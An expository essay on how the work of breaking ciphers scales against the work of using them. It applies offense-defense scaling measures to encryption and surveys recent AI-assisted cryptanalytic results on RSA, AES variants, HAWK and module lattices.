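# Cryptographic Work Factors as a Model of Defense-Favoring Scaling

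## What a work factor is and how it grows with key length

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so a key of k bits is one of 2^k possible strings. An attacker without the key can try every possible key on a scrambled message until one works, a method called brute force. The work factor of a cipher, or of any other protection, is the amount of work an attacker must do to defeat it. With a good cipher, a slightly longer key adds little to the user's work but multiplies the work factor many times over. This makes encryption a useful test case for studying the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending in a given kind of conflict.

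Suppose an attacker can test 10^18 keys a second. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, and the attacker can try them all in 0.07 seconds. Trying every 80-bit key takes about 14 days, and trying every 128-bit key takes about 10^13 years, hundreds of times the age of the universe. On average the attacker finds the right key halfway through the search, which halves each figure. If the attacker's machines become a thousand times faster, adding ten bits to the key multiplies the number of possibilities by 2^10, or 1,024, so the search takes about as long as it did before.

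According to Oregon State University's *Modern Cryptography*, designers of modern ciphers aim to force an adversary to spend nearly as much time as trying every key would take. Cryptographers express the difficulty of breaking a cipher as a security level, where b bits of security means that the best known attack takes about 2^b operations. A cipher with a k-bit key has a security level of k bits as long as nobody knows an attack better than brute force.

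The unit of a work factor is loosely defined. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, refers to 2^s operations "of some kind", and an operation in one attack may take far longer than an operation in another. The draft adds that better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using a single number for very different algorithms. NIST therefore places newer algorithms in categories defined by comparison. Breaking an algorithm in the lowest category should be at least as hard as searching for a cipher's 128-bit key.

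### Attack cost as a design goal

The idea goes back at least to 1949, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a cipher's "work characteristic" as the average amount of work, in man-hours for example, needed to find the key from an intercepted message of a given length. Shannon pointed out that a long enough message usually fits only one key, so the sender is protected only by the work of finding it. He also did a version of the arithmetic above for a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. This cipher has 26! possible keys, equivalent to about 88 bits, and a machine that tried one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to search them. But the cipher can be solved quickly by counting letter frequencies, so the number of keys sets only an upper limit on the work factor.

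Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, wrote that enciphering and deciphering should be inexpensive and that any successful attack should be too complex to be economical. They called such a system computationally secure, because an attacker with unlimited computing power would still break it. The one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length, resists even that attacker, but its keys are too long for most uses.

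Their paper also proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line, and estimated how much harder it would be to break the scheme than to use it. Each user raises a fixed number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. If the prime has b bits, repeated squaring does this in at most 2b multiplications. An eavesdropper must work backwards from the remainder to the power, and the best method the authors knew took about 2^(b/2) operations. With a 200-bit prime, the users perform at most 400 multiplications and the eavesdropper about 2^100 operations, or 10^30. The paper concluded that the attacker's effort "grows exponentially relative to legitimate efforts".

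That estimate was too high because the best method known in 1976 was not close to the best possible. The 1976 formula gives a 3,072-bit prime 1,536 bits of security, but NIST now credits it with 128.

Let k be the key length in bits. The user's work is polynomial in k, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of k, such as k^2. The guesser's work grows exponentially, in proportion to 2^k, so each added bit doubles it. If the user's work grows as k^2, moving from 128 to 129 bits increases it by about 1.6% while doubling the guesser's. The ratio of the guesser's work to the user's is then proportional to 2^k / k^2, which grows without limit as k increases.

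The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher (one in which sender and receiver share the same key), follows this pattern. AES scrambles each block of data in repeated rounds. Going from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, which is 40% more work, and squares the number of possible keys, from about 3.4 × 10^38 to about 1.2 × 10^77. The 40% is added to an already small amount of work. Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* (2013) notes that tablets and phones can encrypt and stream films in real time with almost no computing effort. AES comes in only three key sizes, so the exponential law strictly describes an idealized family of ciphers to which AES belongs, and AES itself supplies only three points.

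### Smaller gaps

Many cryptographic protections have a much narrower gap than this. Password checking is the clearest example. In the login procedure that Diffie and Hellman describe, a computer stores the output of a one-way function instead of the password itself. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. At each login, the computer applies the function to the password entered and compares the result with the stored output. Diffie and Hellman considered a million instructions per login a reasonable limit (about ten cents' worth of computing in 1976) and hoped that reversing the function would take 10^30 instructions.

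A thief who steals the stored outputs can take an easier route and run the function on likely passwords. Many systems now make the function deliberately slow for this reason, which increases the computing needed for every guess and every honest login by the same factor. Trying a million likely passwords takes as much computing as a million logins, whether the function takes a microsecond or a second. The ratio of the thief's work to the user's therefore depends entirely on how hard the password is to guess. Slow hashing is still worth having, because a delay that the user hardly notices is repeated for each of the thief's million guesses.

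Diffie and Hellman gave an example with a somewhat wider gap, though they called it useless. The user enciphers a block of m bits by multiplying it by an m-by-m matrix, which takes about m^2 operations. The attacker has to invert the matrix, which takes about m^3. The attacker therefore does about m times as much work as the user, so a ratio of a million to one would require blocks of a million bits.

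Ralph Merkle found a better ratio as a student at Berkeley in 1974, and his early drafts appear in Merkle (2002), *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*. Two strangers again want to agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything. In the published version, *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 1978), the first person prepares n puzzles. Each puzzle is an encrypted message containing a serial number and a full-length key, and the encryption is weak enough that anyone can break it in about n attempts. The second person picks one puzzle at random, solves it, and sends back the serial number openly. The first person then looks up the key that goes with that number. The eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle the number came from, so they have to solve half of the puzzles on average, which takes about n^2/2 units of work compared with about n for each user.

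Methods built only from ingredients like these cannot provide the exponential gap that Merkle wanted and saw no reason to rule out. In *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, Barak and Mahmoody (2008) used the random-oracle model, in which everyone, including the attacker, can query the same perfectly random function, and work is measured only by the number of queries. They proved that if the users make n queries each, an eavesdropper can find the key with a number of queries proportional to n^2. The best earlier attack needed about n^6, which left room for a protocol that takes 10^9 operations to run and 10^54 to break. Their result means that breaking such a protocol takes only about 10^18 operations, ignoring constants, which the attacker imagined above could perform in one second.

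Whether a quadratic gap is useful depends on how much computation and communication the users can manage. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) accepts that such a gap can be enough on modern hardware, but doubts that Merkle's scheme is practical, because the users have to send each other roughly as many bits as they make queries. Diffie and Hellman had raised the same objection, noting that if the exchange is limited to one megabit, the attacker does only about 10,000 times the users' work. Merkle, however, argued that the gap grows as computers improve, and Barak and Mahmoody repeat his argument. The ratio of the attacker's work to the users' work is n^2 to n, or n, so it increases when faster machines let the users choose a larger n, even if the attacker's machines get faster too.

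### RSA and the middle ground

RSA, a widely used public-key system, lies between the quadratic gap and the exponential one. An RSA key contains a number N that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor N can recover the private key. Factoring N is much easier than trying every possible key. The best general method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, has a running time of roughly exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). The exponent grows only a little faster than the cube root of the key length, so a key five times as long about doubles the exponent. This growth is called subexponential because it is slower than any exponential in the key length, but it is still faster than any polynomial.

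NIST's equivalences follow this curve. NIST rates 1,024-bit RSA at 80 bits of security at most, 2,048-bit at 112, 3,072-bit at 128, 7,680-bit at 192 and 15,360-bit at 256. The gains shrink as keys get longer. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits adds at least 32 bits of security, the next 1,024 bits add 16, and beyond 7,680 bits each further 1,024 adds fewer than nine.

Using a b-bit private key requires an exponentiation, which takes up to 2b multiplications of b-bit numbers. Each multiplication takes about b^2 steps by the schoolbook method, so the total is up to about 2b^3 steps. Moving from 3,072 to 15,360 bits makes the key five times as long and the user's work 125 times as great. The attacker's work grows far more, by a factor of 2^128. AES users, however, get the same increase in the attacker's work with only 40% more rounds. Public-key systems are already slow, as much as 100 times slower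 than symmetric ones for short messages according to Nautilus, so users usually send a short symmetric key by the public-key method and encrypt everything else with that key.

Newer public-key systems based on elliptic curves provide more security per bit of key than RSA. NIST equates a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with 128 bits of security and a 512-bit key with 256, so the bits of security are half the key length, as Diffie and Hellman had hoped for their own system. Symmetric ciphers come closest to the full exponential gap, with one bit of security for each bit of key.

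One way to compare these gaps is by the extra work each user must do to offset a thousandfold increase in an attacker's speed.

| Protection | User's cost | Attacker's cost | Price of offsetting a thousandfold faster attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow password hashing | c per login | c × number of likely passwords | 1,000 times the work |
| Matrix cipher | m^2 | m^3 | 100 times the work |
| Merkle's puzzles | n | about n^2 | about 32 times the work |
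| RSA, from 3,072 bits | about b^3 | subexponential in b | about 720 more bits, a little under twice the work |
| Symmetric cipher, from 128 bits | polynomial in k | 2^k | 10 more bits, a few percent more work |

The RSA figure is a linear interpolation between two of NIST's rows, and the last row assumes a version of AES that nobody has standardized, but neither approximation affects the ordering.

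### Cost at one key size and growth across key sizes

In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an RSA key of that size has about 74 bits of security. On September 19 Stephen Weis broke Lu's record by factoring an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the computation took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, which implies roughly 1,100 processors running at once. In November Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures under 1,024-bit RSA keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

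These results concern the cost of an attack at a particular key size, which is separate from how that cost grows as keys lengthen. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. A change of that sort lowers the cost by some factor at every key size but doesn't change how it grows, so the user can compensate with a somewhat longer key. A new method that altered the exponent in the factoring formula would be far more serious, even if it saved nothing at 896 bits, because each added bit of key would then raise the cost of an attack by less than before.

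Cryptographers use two definitions of security. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe a concrete approach, which measures what an attacker with a given amount of computing can achieve against a given key. This measure matters in practice, but precise statements are hard to prove, and hardware keeps improving. The asymptotic approach describes how security changes as keys get longer, so it doesn't measure the security of any particular key. It calls a scheme secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in the key length k has only a negligible chance of success, meaning that the chance eventually falls below 1/p(k) for every positive polynomial p.

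The two measures can rank the same protections in opposite orders. A 56-bit symmetric key belongs to a family with an exponential gap, but the attacker with 10^18 guesses a second would find it in less than a tenth of a second. Merkle's puzzles have only a quadratic gap, but with n at 10^12 the same attacker would need about six days to break them. To last 10^13 years, as a 128-bit cipher does, the puzzles would need n above 10^19, and the two users would have to do that much work each time they wanted a key.

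## Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure of scaling, applied to encryption

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. If two neighboring countries both double their ground forces, the ratio between them stays the same, but an invasion may become easier or harder. Similarly, the work needed to break one encryption key does not show how that work grows with key length. Their main cases are ground invasions and the search for unknown software flaws, and they look briefly at missiles and drone swarms.

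The main text and bibliography of Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 article do not discuss encryption. Garfinkel's *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (2021) surveys blockchains and methods of computing on confidential data, but has no chapter on offense-defense scaling. The encryption figures below therefore extend the 2019 article's method and are not among its findings.

### Measuring the balance

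The method starts from a contest success function, F(A,D), which gives the expected value of S, a measure of the attack's success, when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Economists who use such functions usually count a contest as won or lost, but Garfinkel and Dafoe also allow degrees of success, such as the area an army captures. Investments can be in money, in capabilities such as armored divisions, or in the utility each side gives up.

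Two metrics follow from F. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gets the attacker to a chosen level of success, S*:

D / min{A : F(A,D) = S*}

If the defender spends $10 million, the ratio is 2 when the attacker needs $5 million to reach that level and 0.5 when the attacker needs $20 million. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The other metric, success-from-a-ratio, holds the ratio of the two investments fixed and gives the attacker's expected success. When both sides spend the same amount, it is F(D,D).

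Scaling is how these metrics change as D grows. It is offensive if a metric rises and defensive if it falls. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, the metric rises at low levels of investment and falls at high ones.

Some earlier definitions of the offense-defense balance did not allow it to change with the level of investment. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones described the balance as the investment ratio an attacker needs for victory, for example $3 million against $1 million, or 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this definition implies $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which need not be true. They give the example of a defender building a wall along a border. Half a wall leaves a gap where the attacker can concentrate, so a whole wall gives much more than twice the protection of half a wall.

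In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This ratio can vary with the defender's spending, but the definition still assumes that success is all or nothing. Ratio-for-success generalizes the definition and inverts the ratio, so a higher value means a greater advantage for offense.

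A constant ratio is still possible as a special case. Making a password hash slower, for example, leaves ratio-for-success unchanged.

### Two cases that favor attackers first

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which point the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. To break through, the attacker must outnumber the defender at that point, by 3:1 according to a military rule of thumb. Only a limited number of troops can fight effectively in one place.

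Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a case with ten points and a required local advantage of 2:1. One unit is the largest force that fits at a single point. By their formula, 0.8 units break through when each army has one unit, 1.2 when each has two or three, and 0.8 when each has four. At five units nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can bring no more than one unit to any of them. They see the same dynamic in the Normandy landings of 1944, where the Allies' deception forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites. Germany might have been able to defend all of those sites if both sides had had much larger forces.

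Their other model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. The "defender" here is everyone with an interest in patching the software. The system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker's expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed. If N = 10 and both sides make equal effort, the attacker expects 1.6 zero days at effort 2, 2.5 at effort 5, 1.6 at effort 8 and none at effort 10. Ratio-for-success, with a target of one zero day, follows the same curve as long as the attacker can reach the target. When the defender's effort is 5, the attacker needs two units to expect one zero day, so the ratio is 2.5.

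When both sides put in little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both leaves the attacker with more zero-days. At high effort the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and once it has found all ten, even an attacker with a thousand times the budget has no zero-days left to find.

The model makes three assumptions:

- The flaws that one side finds are uncorrelated with the flaws that the other side finds.
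- No new flaws appear during the period.
- The number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left.

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable adjustments, such as diminishing returns on effort, don't change the basic pattern. They add that correlated discoveries help the defender, because the attacker then finds fewer flaws that the defender doesn't know about. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who puts in equal effort never finds a zero day.

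The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find. If so, defensive searching achieves little, and more searching on both sides strongly favors attackers. The model supports this conclusion when flaws are plentiful. With 1,000 flaws and ten units of effort on each side, the attacker finds ten flaws, of which 9.9 on average are zero days.

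### The same measure for a cipher

For a cipher, let A be the number of keys the attacker can try. The chance of finding the right one grows in proportion to A, so the contest success function for a k-bit key is

F(A,k) = min(1, A / 2^k)

Suppose the defender pays one unit for each bit of key, so that D = k. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier uses a similar approximation. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, writes that doubling the key length at most doubles the defender's work. An attacker who wants to be certain of success must pay 2^k, so ratio-for-success is

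k / 2^k

This is 0.5 at one and two bits, about 0.01 at 10 bits, about 0.00002 at 20 bits, and about 4 × 10^-37 at 128 bits. Encryption therefore shows defensive scaling almost from the start, with no phase that favors offense. The table gives the attacker's success in all three cases when the two sides invest equally. The units differ, so only the shapes of the columns are comparable.

| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through (10 points) | Expected zero days (10 flaws) | Chance of finding the key |
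|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.00002 |

The result does not depend much on exactly how the work of encryption grows with key length. If the defender's work grows as k^2 instead of k, the ratio rises until the key reaches three bits and then falls. With any other polynomial, the ratio also stops rising eventually, and for the powers that occur in practice it does so at key lengths too short to be useful. The chance of success that the attacker aims for does not matter much either. An attacker who accepts a one-in-a-million chance needs a millionth of the guesses, but adding about 20 bits to the key cancels that reduction.

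A large budget helps the attacker less as keys get longer. An attacker who outspends the defender by a million to one is certain to find any key of up to 24 bits. At 25 bits the chance is about 75%, and at 40 bits it is about 1 in 27,000.

The choice of units matters more. Cost is a more informative unit here than capability, because attackers pay for computation and each added bit doubles the computation they need. Garfinkel and Dafoe also allow investments to be measured as capabilities, and one could describe an attacker's capability as the longest key it can search. A k-bit key would then require a capability of k, so the ratio would be 1 at every length and the metric would not show the defender's advantage.

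The term "defensive scaling" also covers cases where ratio-for-success falls at very different speeds. With Merkle's puzzles, the gap between the attacker's work and the users' work is only quadratic, so the ratio is about 1/n, where n is the work each user does. It still falls as n increases, but each user must do about a million units of work to bring it down to one in a million, while a cipher reaches that ratio with a 25-bit key.

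### Covering a surface and enlarging a search

Garfinkel and Dafoe trace OD-scaling in both of their cases to the same mechanism. Each conflict takes place over an attack surface, the set of points where an attacker might get in, and each side covers some of those points. Four conditions are together sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary:

- Local defense superiority: the attacker achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender covers fully.
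- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender somewhere, and to profit from it.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

Brute-force search of a cipher's keys meets only some of these conditions. If each possible key is a point of attack, the defender can never cover the correct one, because it always decrypts the message. There is exactly one such gap at every key length, and a longer key only adds more incorrect keys that the attacker might try. The attacker's chance of success therefore approaches zero as the key gets longer but never reaches it, whereas in the zero-day model it reaches zero once the defender has found the last flaw.

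A larger search space helps a defender who relies on encryption but hurts one who has to find software flaws, because the added keys are all wrong while each added flaw is another way in. Adding one bit to a key halves the chance that a given guess is right. With five units of effort on each side, doubling the number of flaws from 10 to 20 raises the expected number of zero days from 2.5 to 3.75. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes network security as almost the reverse of encryption, with attackers facing a bounded search while defenders must account for every possible path.

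Saturation is the most demanding of the four conditions. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that a defender who keeps finding and repairing weaknesses eventually covers a finite attack surface completely if every open weakness has at least some fixed chance of discovery in each round, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, their bound guarantees a 95% chance of full coverage after 991 rounds. If the surface grows forever, the defender still covers each attack eventually, but some attack can remain open at every moment. This problem doesn't arise under the zero-day model's assumption that no new flaws appear.

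That model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Many organizations cannot do this. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), most companies rely heavily on legacy software and have too few security staff.

A defender can get closer to the cipher's advantage by stacking defenses. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers an attacker who must get past n independent defenses in a single attempt, where each fails with probability p. To have a small chance L of at least one success, the attacker needs about L/p^n attempts. If each defense fails half the time, adding another doubles the number of attempts needed, just as adding a bit to a key does.

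The advantage shrinks when attackers learn from their failures. In another of Lohn's models, a defense stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. The expected number of failed attempts is then n(1 − p)/p, where n is the number of defenses and p is the chance that each one fails, so it grows only in proportion to n. With ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who starts afresh every time needs about 4,600 attempts on average, while one who learns gets through after about 13 failures. With a good cipher, a wrong guess rules out only that one key, so the attacker has no partial progress to build on.

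### When technology scales up both sides

Technology can shift the balance by creating a new form of conflict or by giving an existing one a different contest success function. Garfinkel and Dafoe highlight a third pathway, in which the function stays the same but technology increases what both sides put into it. They expect AI to make this pathway more important because software is cheap to copy and run in greater quantity.

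In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the effects of having more of an existing weapon are easier to foresee than the effects of new forms of force. Increases in quantity may have effects that follow a regular pattern, while new weapons call for new tactics, which armies work out partly by trial and error.

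Software follows OD-scaling. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws. The attackers' early advantage may be small if both sides' automated tools tend to find the same flaws. The essay cites Schneier's earlier suggestion that defenders will eventually be able to find and patch every flaw in a program. By June 2026, Schneier considered it unclear which side would win.

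A cipher has no such dangerous early phase. If computing becomes cheaper for everyone and users spend some of the savings on longer keys, the balance immediately shifts in the users' favor. But if users keep the same key length while attackers buy faster machines, A grows and D does not, and the attacker's chance of finding the key rises in proportion to the number of guesses.

Forecasts of this kind depend on having the right function. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, uses a function in which an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and wears down the defender's AI. A larger defensive deployment gives the attacker more to wear down, so defensive investment can raise the attacker's return on further investment.

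A made-up example shows how much this can change the result. The chance of a breach is 50% before either side invests, attack strength grows as the square root of 1 + a, where a is the attacker's investment, and each unit of defense is worth 2/(1 + a). When both sides invest equally, Bono's formula gives a 41% chance of a breach at one unit each, 52% at eight and 63% at 24. Growing investment therefore helps the defender first and the attacker later, which is the opposite of OD-scaling.

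For a cipher, the function A/2^k holds only while brute force is the best known attack. A better attack replaces it with a different function, however much the defender has already invested in key length. Better algorithms have already done this to Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, cutting its security far below their 1976 estimate.

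## What the exponential gap depends on

The gap between the work of using a cipher and the work of breaking it lasts only if no attack requires work that grows much more slowly with key length than brute force does, and if the attacker has no easier way around the cipher. The defender must also be the one who holds the key, and must be able to change keys or algorithms in time.

### Better attacks

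Nobody has proved that a practical cipher forces an attacker to do exponential work. A proof of security for a family of ciphers would also prove that P and NP differ, because a guessed key is quick to check. If P equaled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, so an attacker could find keys in polynomial time.

Cryptographers rely instead on a long record of failed attacks. In *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (2026), Green had AI models estimate the length of that record from about 16,000 candidate papers. By this estimate, breaking P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, would take about 2^69 times the work of the largest such break published. But a long search can still miss a weakness. SIKE, a candidate for a US standard, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*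 (2026).

The same post describes two attacks that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, at a cost of roughly $100,000 each. One is on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. The best earlier attack built a huge table of intermediate results, then tried 256 values at one stage and looked up each one. Claude found a way to label the entries so that all 256 values give the same label, which lets the attacker skip that guess. The labels take longer to compute, but after other savings the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast, equivalent to removing 8 to 10 bits of key. The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2^105 messages of their choice, and the attack doesn't work on the full cipher.

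Claude made a much larger gain on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on a 13-round version took about 2^86 steps, and Claude's attack takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Full LEA has 24 rounds. The extra rounds are a safety margin, and the computation they add for users grows only in proportion to their number.

In its other main result, Claude found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme. The symmetry narrows the search for the key, reducing the expected work of an attack on HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 to 2^38. Anthropic describes this as halving the effective key size. The effect on larger versions is less certain. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of security, down from a target of 128, and perhaps as few as 81. The work required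 still grows exponentially with key size, so longer keys restore the lost security, but doubling their size removes much of HAWK's appeal.

A quantum computer could halve the exponent in the number of steps needed to search for the key of any symmetric cipher. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds one key among 2^k in about 2^(k/2) steps, so finding a 128-bit key would take about 2^64 quantum steps and finding a 256-bit key about 2^128. Users of AES can compensate by switching to 256-bit keys. The search also parallelizes poorly, because a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times faster than one.

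Shor's algorithm, from 1994, is far more damaging to RSA and elliptic curves. On a large enough quantum computer, it would factor a b-bit number in roughly b^3 steps with schoolbook arithmetic, and the user's work grows at the same rate. Longer keys would then increase both sides' work by about the same factor, as slow password hashing does.

### The attack on lattices

This threat led NIST to adopt post-quantum standards, which should withstand quantum computers. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker must solve a large set of equations whose answers contain small random errors, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The standards keep keys short by using module lattices, which are made of structured blocks. Each block's size is its degree,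 n, and the number of blocks is the rank, k.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen it in advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k. At a fixed rank this is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial and grows a little faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

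n^(log2 n) equals 2 to the power (log2 n)^2. The exponent is 64 for n = 256, 81 for n = 512 and 100 for n = 1,024. With exponential growth, each doubling of n would double the exponent.

CIRG replies that the attack has no effect at the sizes people use. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way, and the older attacks, which need vastly less computation, are already far from feasible. The attack also exploits growth in n, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and add security by raising the rank, which for ML-KEM goes from two to four. Since the rank appears in the exponent of the running time, raising it still makes the attack take much longer.

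This reply is convincing for now, but it depends on nobody finding a version that needs less computation, and CIRG expects improvements soon. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the added structure.

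### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, AI had refuted a more general conjecture about exponential work, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that no algorithm could solve every case of 3-SAT with n variables in subexponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula built from short clauses. OpenAI announced the refutation on October 26. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the proof checker Lean verified a running time of about 2^(O(n (log log n)^2 / √log n)).

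Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm saves nothing in practice.

The hypothesis was about the hardest formulas, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. So even while the hypothesis stood, it did not guarantee that any cipher was secure. The new algorithm doesn't break ciphers directly either. An attacker can write AES as a formula, but the formula needs a variable for roughly every logical operation, tens of thousands in all. Even with a small saving on an exponent that large, solving the formula would take far more work than trying 2^128 keys.

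Attacks on public-key systems can use more compact formulas. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote when prompted by the cryptographer Nigel Smart, applies the refutation to structured lattices. It gives a subexponential attack for ordinary computers, at least when the random errors are small enough. The derivation presents this as a theoretical result and gives no size at which the attack would beat existing ones. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) had already given a subexponential attack on some unstructured lattices, using a different method that does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

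A group in Bochum did the same for elliptic curves, according to kjfriedo's Slovak-language news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Their algorithm takes about 2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4))) steps on a b-bit curve. Because (log b)^(1/4) grows so slowly, doubling b from 256 to 512 still multiplies the exponent by about 1.94.

The next table compares these kinds of attack on an imaginary scheme that has 64 bits of security against brute force at size 256. Rows for attacks that differ from brute force only in growth also start at 64 bits. The figures ignore constants and are not estimates for real systems.

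| Kind of attack | Size 256 | Size 512 | Size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| 500 times faster at every size, like the 7-round AES attack | 55 | 119 | 247 |
| Half the exponent, like Grover's algorithm and roughly the HAWK attack | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Bochum algorithm for elliptic curves | 64 | 124 | 242 |
| Number field sieve for RSA | 64 | 88 | 119 |
| Quasi-polynomial, like the module-lattice attack at fixed rank | 64 | 81 | 100 |
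| Polynomial (b^3), like Shor's algorithm | 64 | 67 | 70 |

An attack that halves the exponent does more harm at size 256 than any of the others shown, but a user can undo it by doubling the key length. Against a polynomial attack, doubling the key length adds only three bits of security.

### Attacks that nobody has published

A system's security level may be overstated if someone has a better attack and hasn't published it. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the methods. They say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

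The statement doesn't name the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a news report by the anoni.net community, cites a cryptographer who more narrowly suspects 256-bit curves, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) still allows the 384-bit curve P-384 during the transition. If the cryptographer is right, longer keys probably still help. The security firm Bitsight, however, reads the NSA's list as an inventory checklist, not a sign that any algorithm on it is broken.

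Symmetric ciphers look safer. Aumasson argues that designers of ciphers and hash functions remove the structure that an attacker could exploit. The hash function BLAKE3 is essentially a long sequence of simple bit operations that don't combine into anything neater. Aumasson borrows the point about messiness from Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*. He adds that most attacks on such designs involve finding patterns in how a change to the input alters the output, and that researchers have already studied such attacks thoroughly.

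The results so far fit the argument about structure. The HAWK and module-lattice attacks both exploit algebraic structure, while Claude's attacks on AES and LEA fall well short of the full number of rounds. The argument from past exploration is weaker, since the LEA attack made a very large gain on an already-studied design. Aumasson also predicted in July that language models would not break any established scheme. The December announcement makes that broader prediction look doubtful, but gives no reason to doubt AES.

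### Ways around the cipher

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, remarked that cryptography is typically "bypassed, not penetrated". An attacker can bypass it by stealing the key, reading the message on the sender's device before encryption or on the recipient's device after decryption, or exploiting a mistake in the software, and a longer key makes none of these harder.

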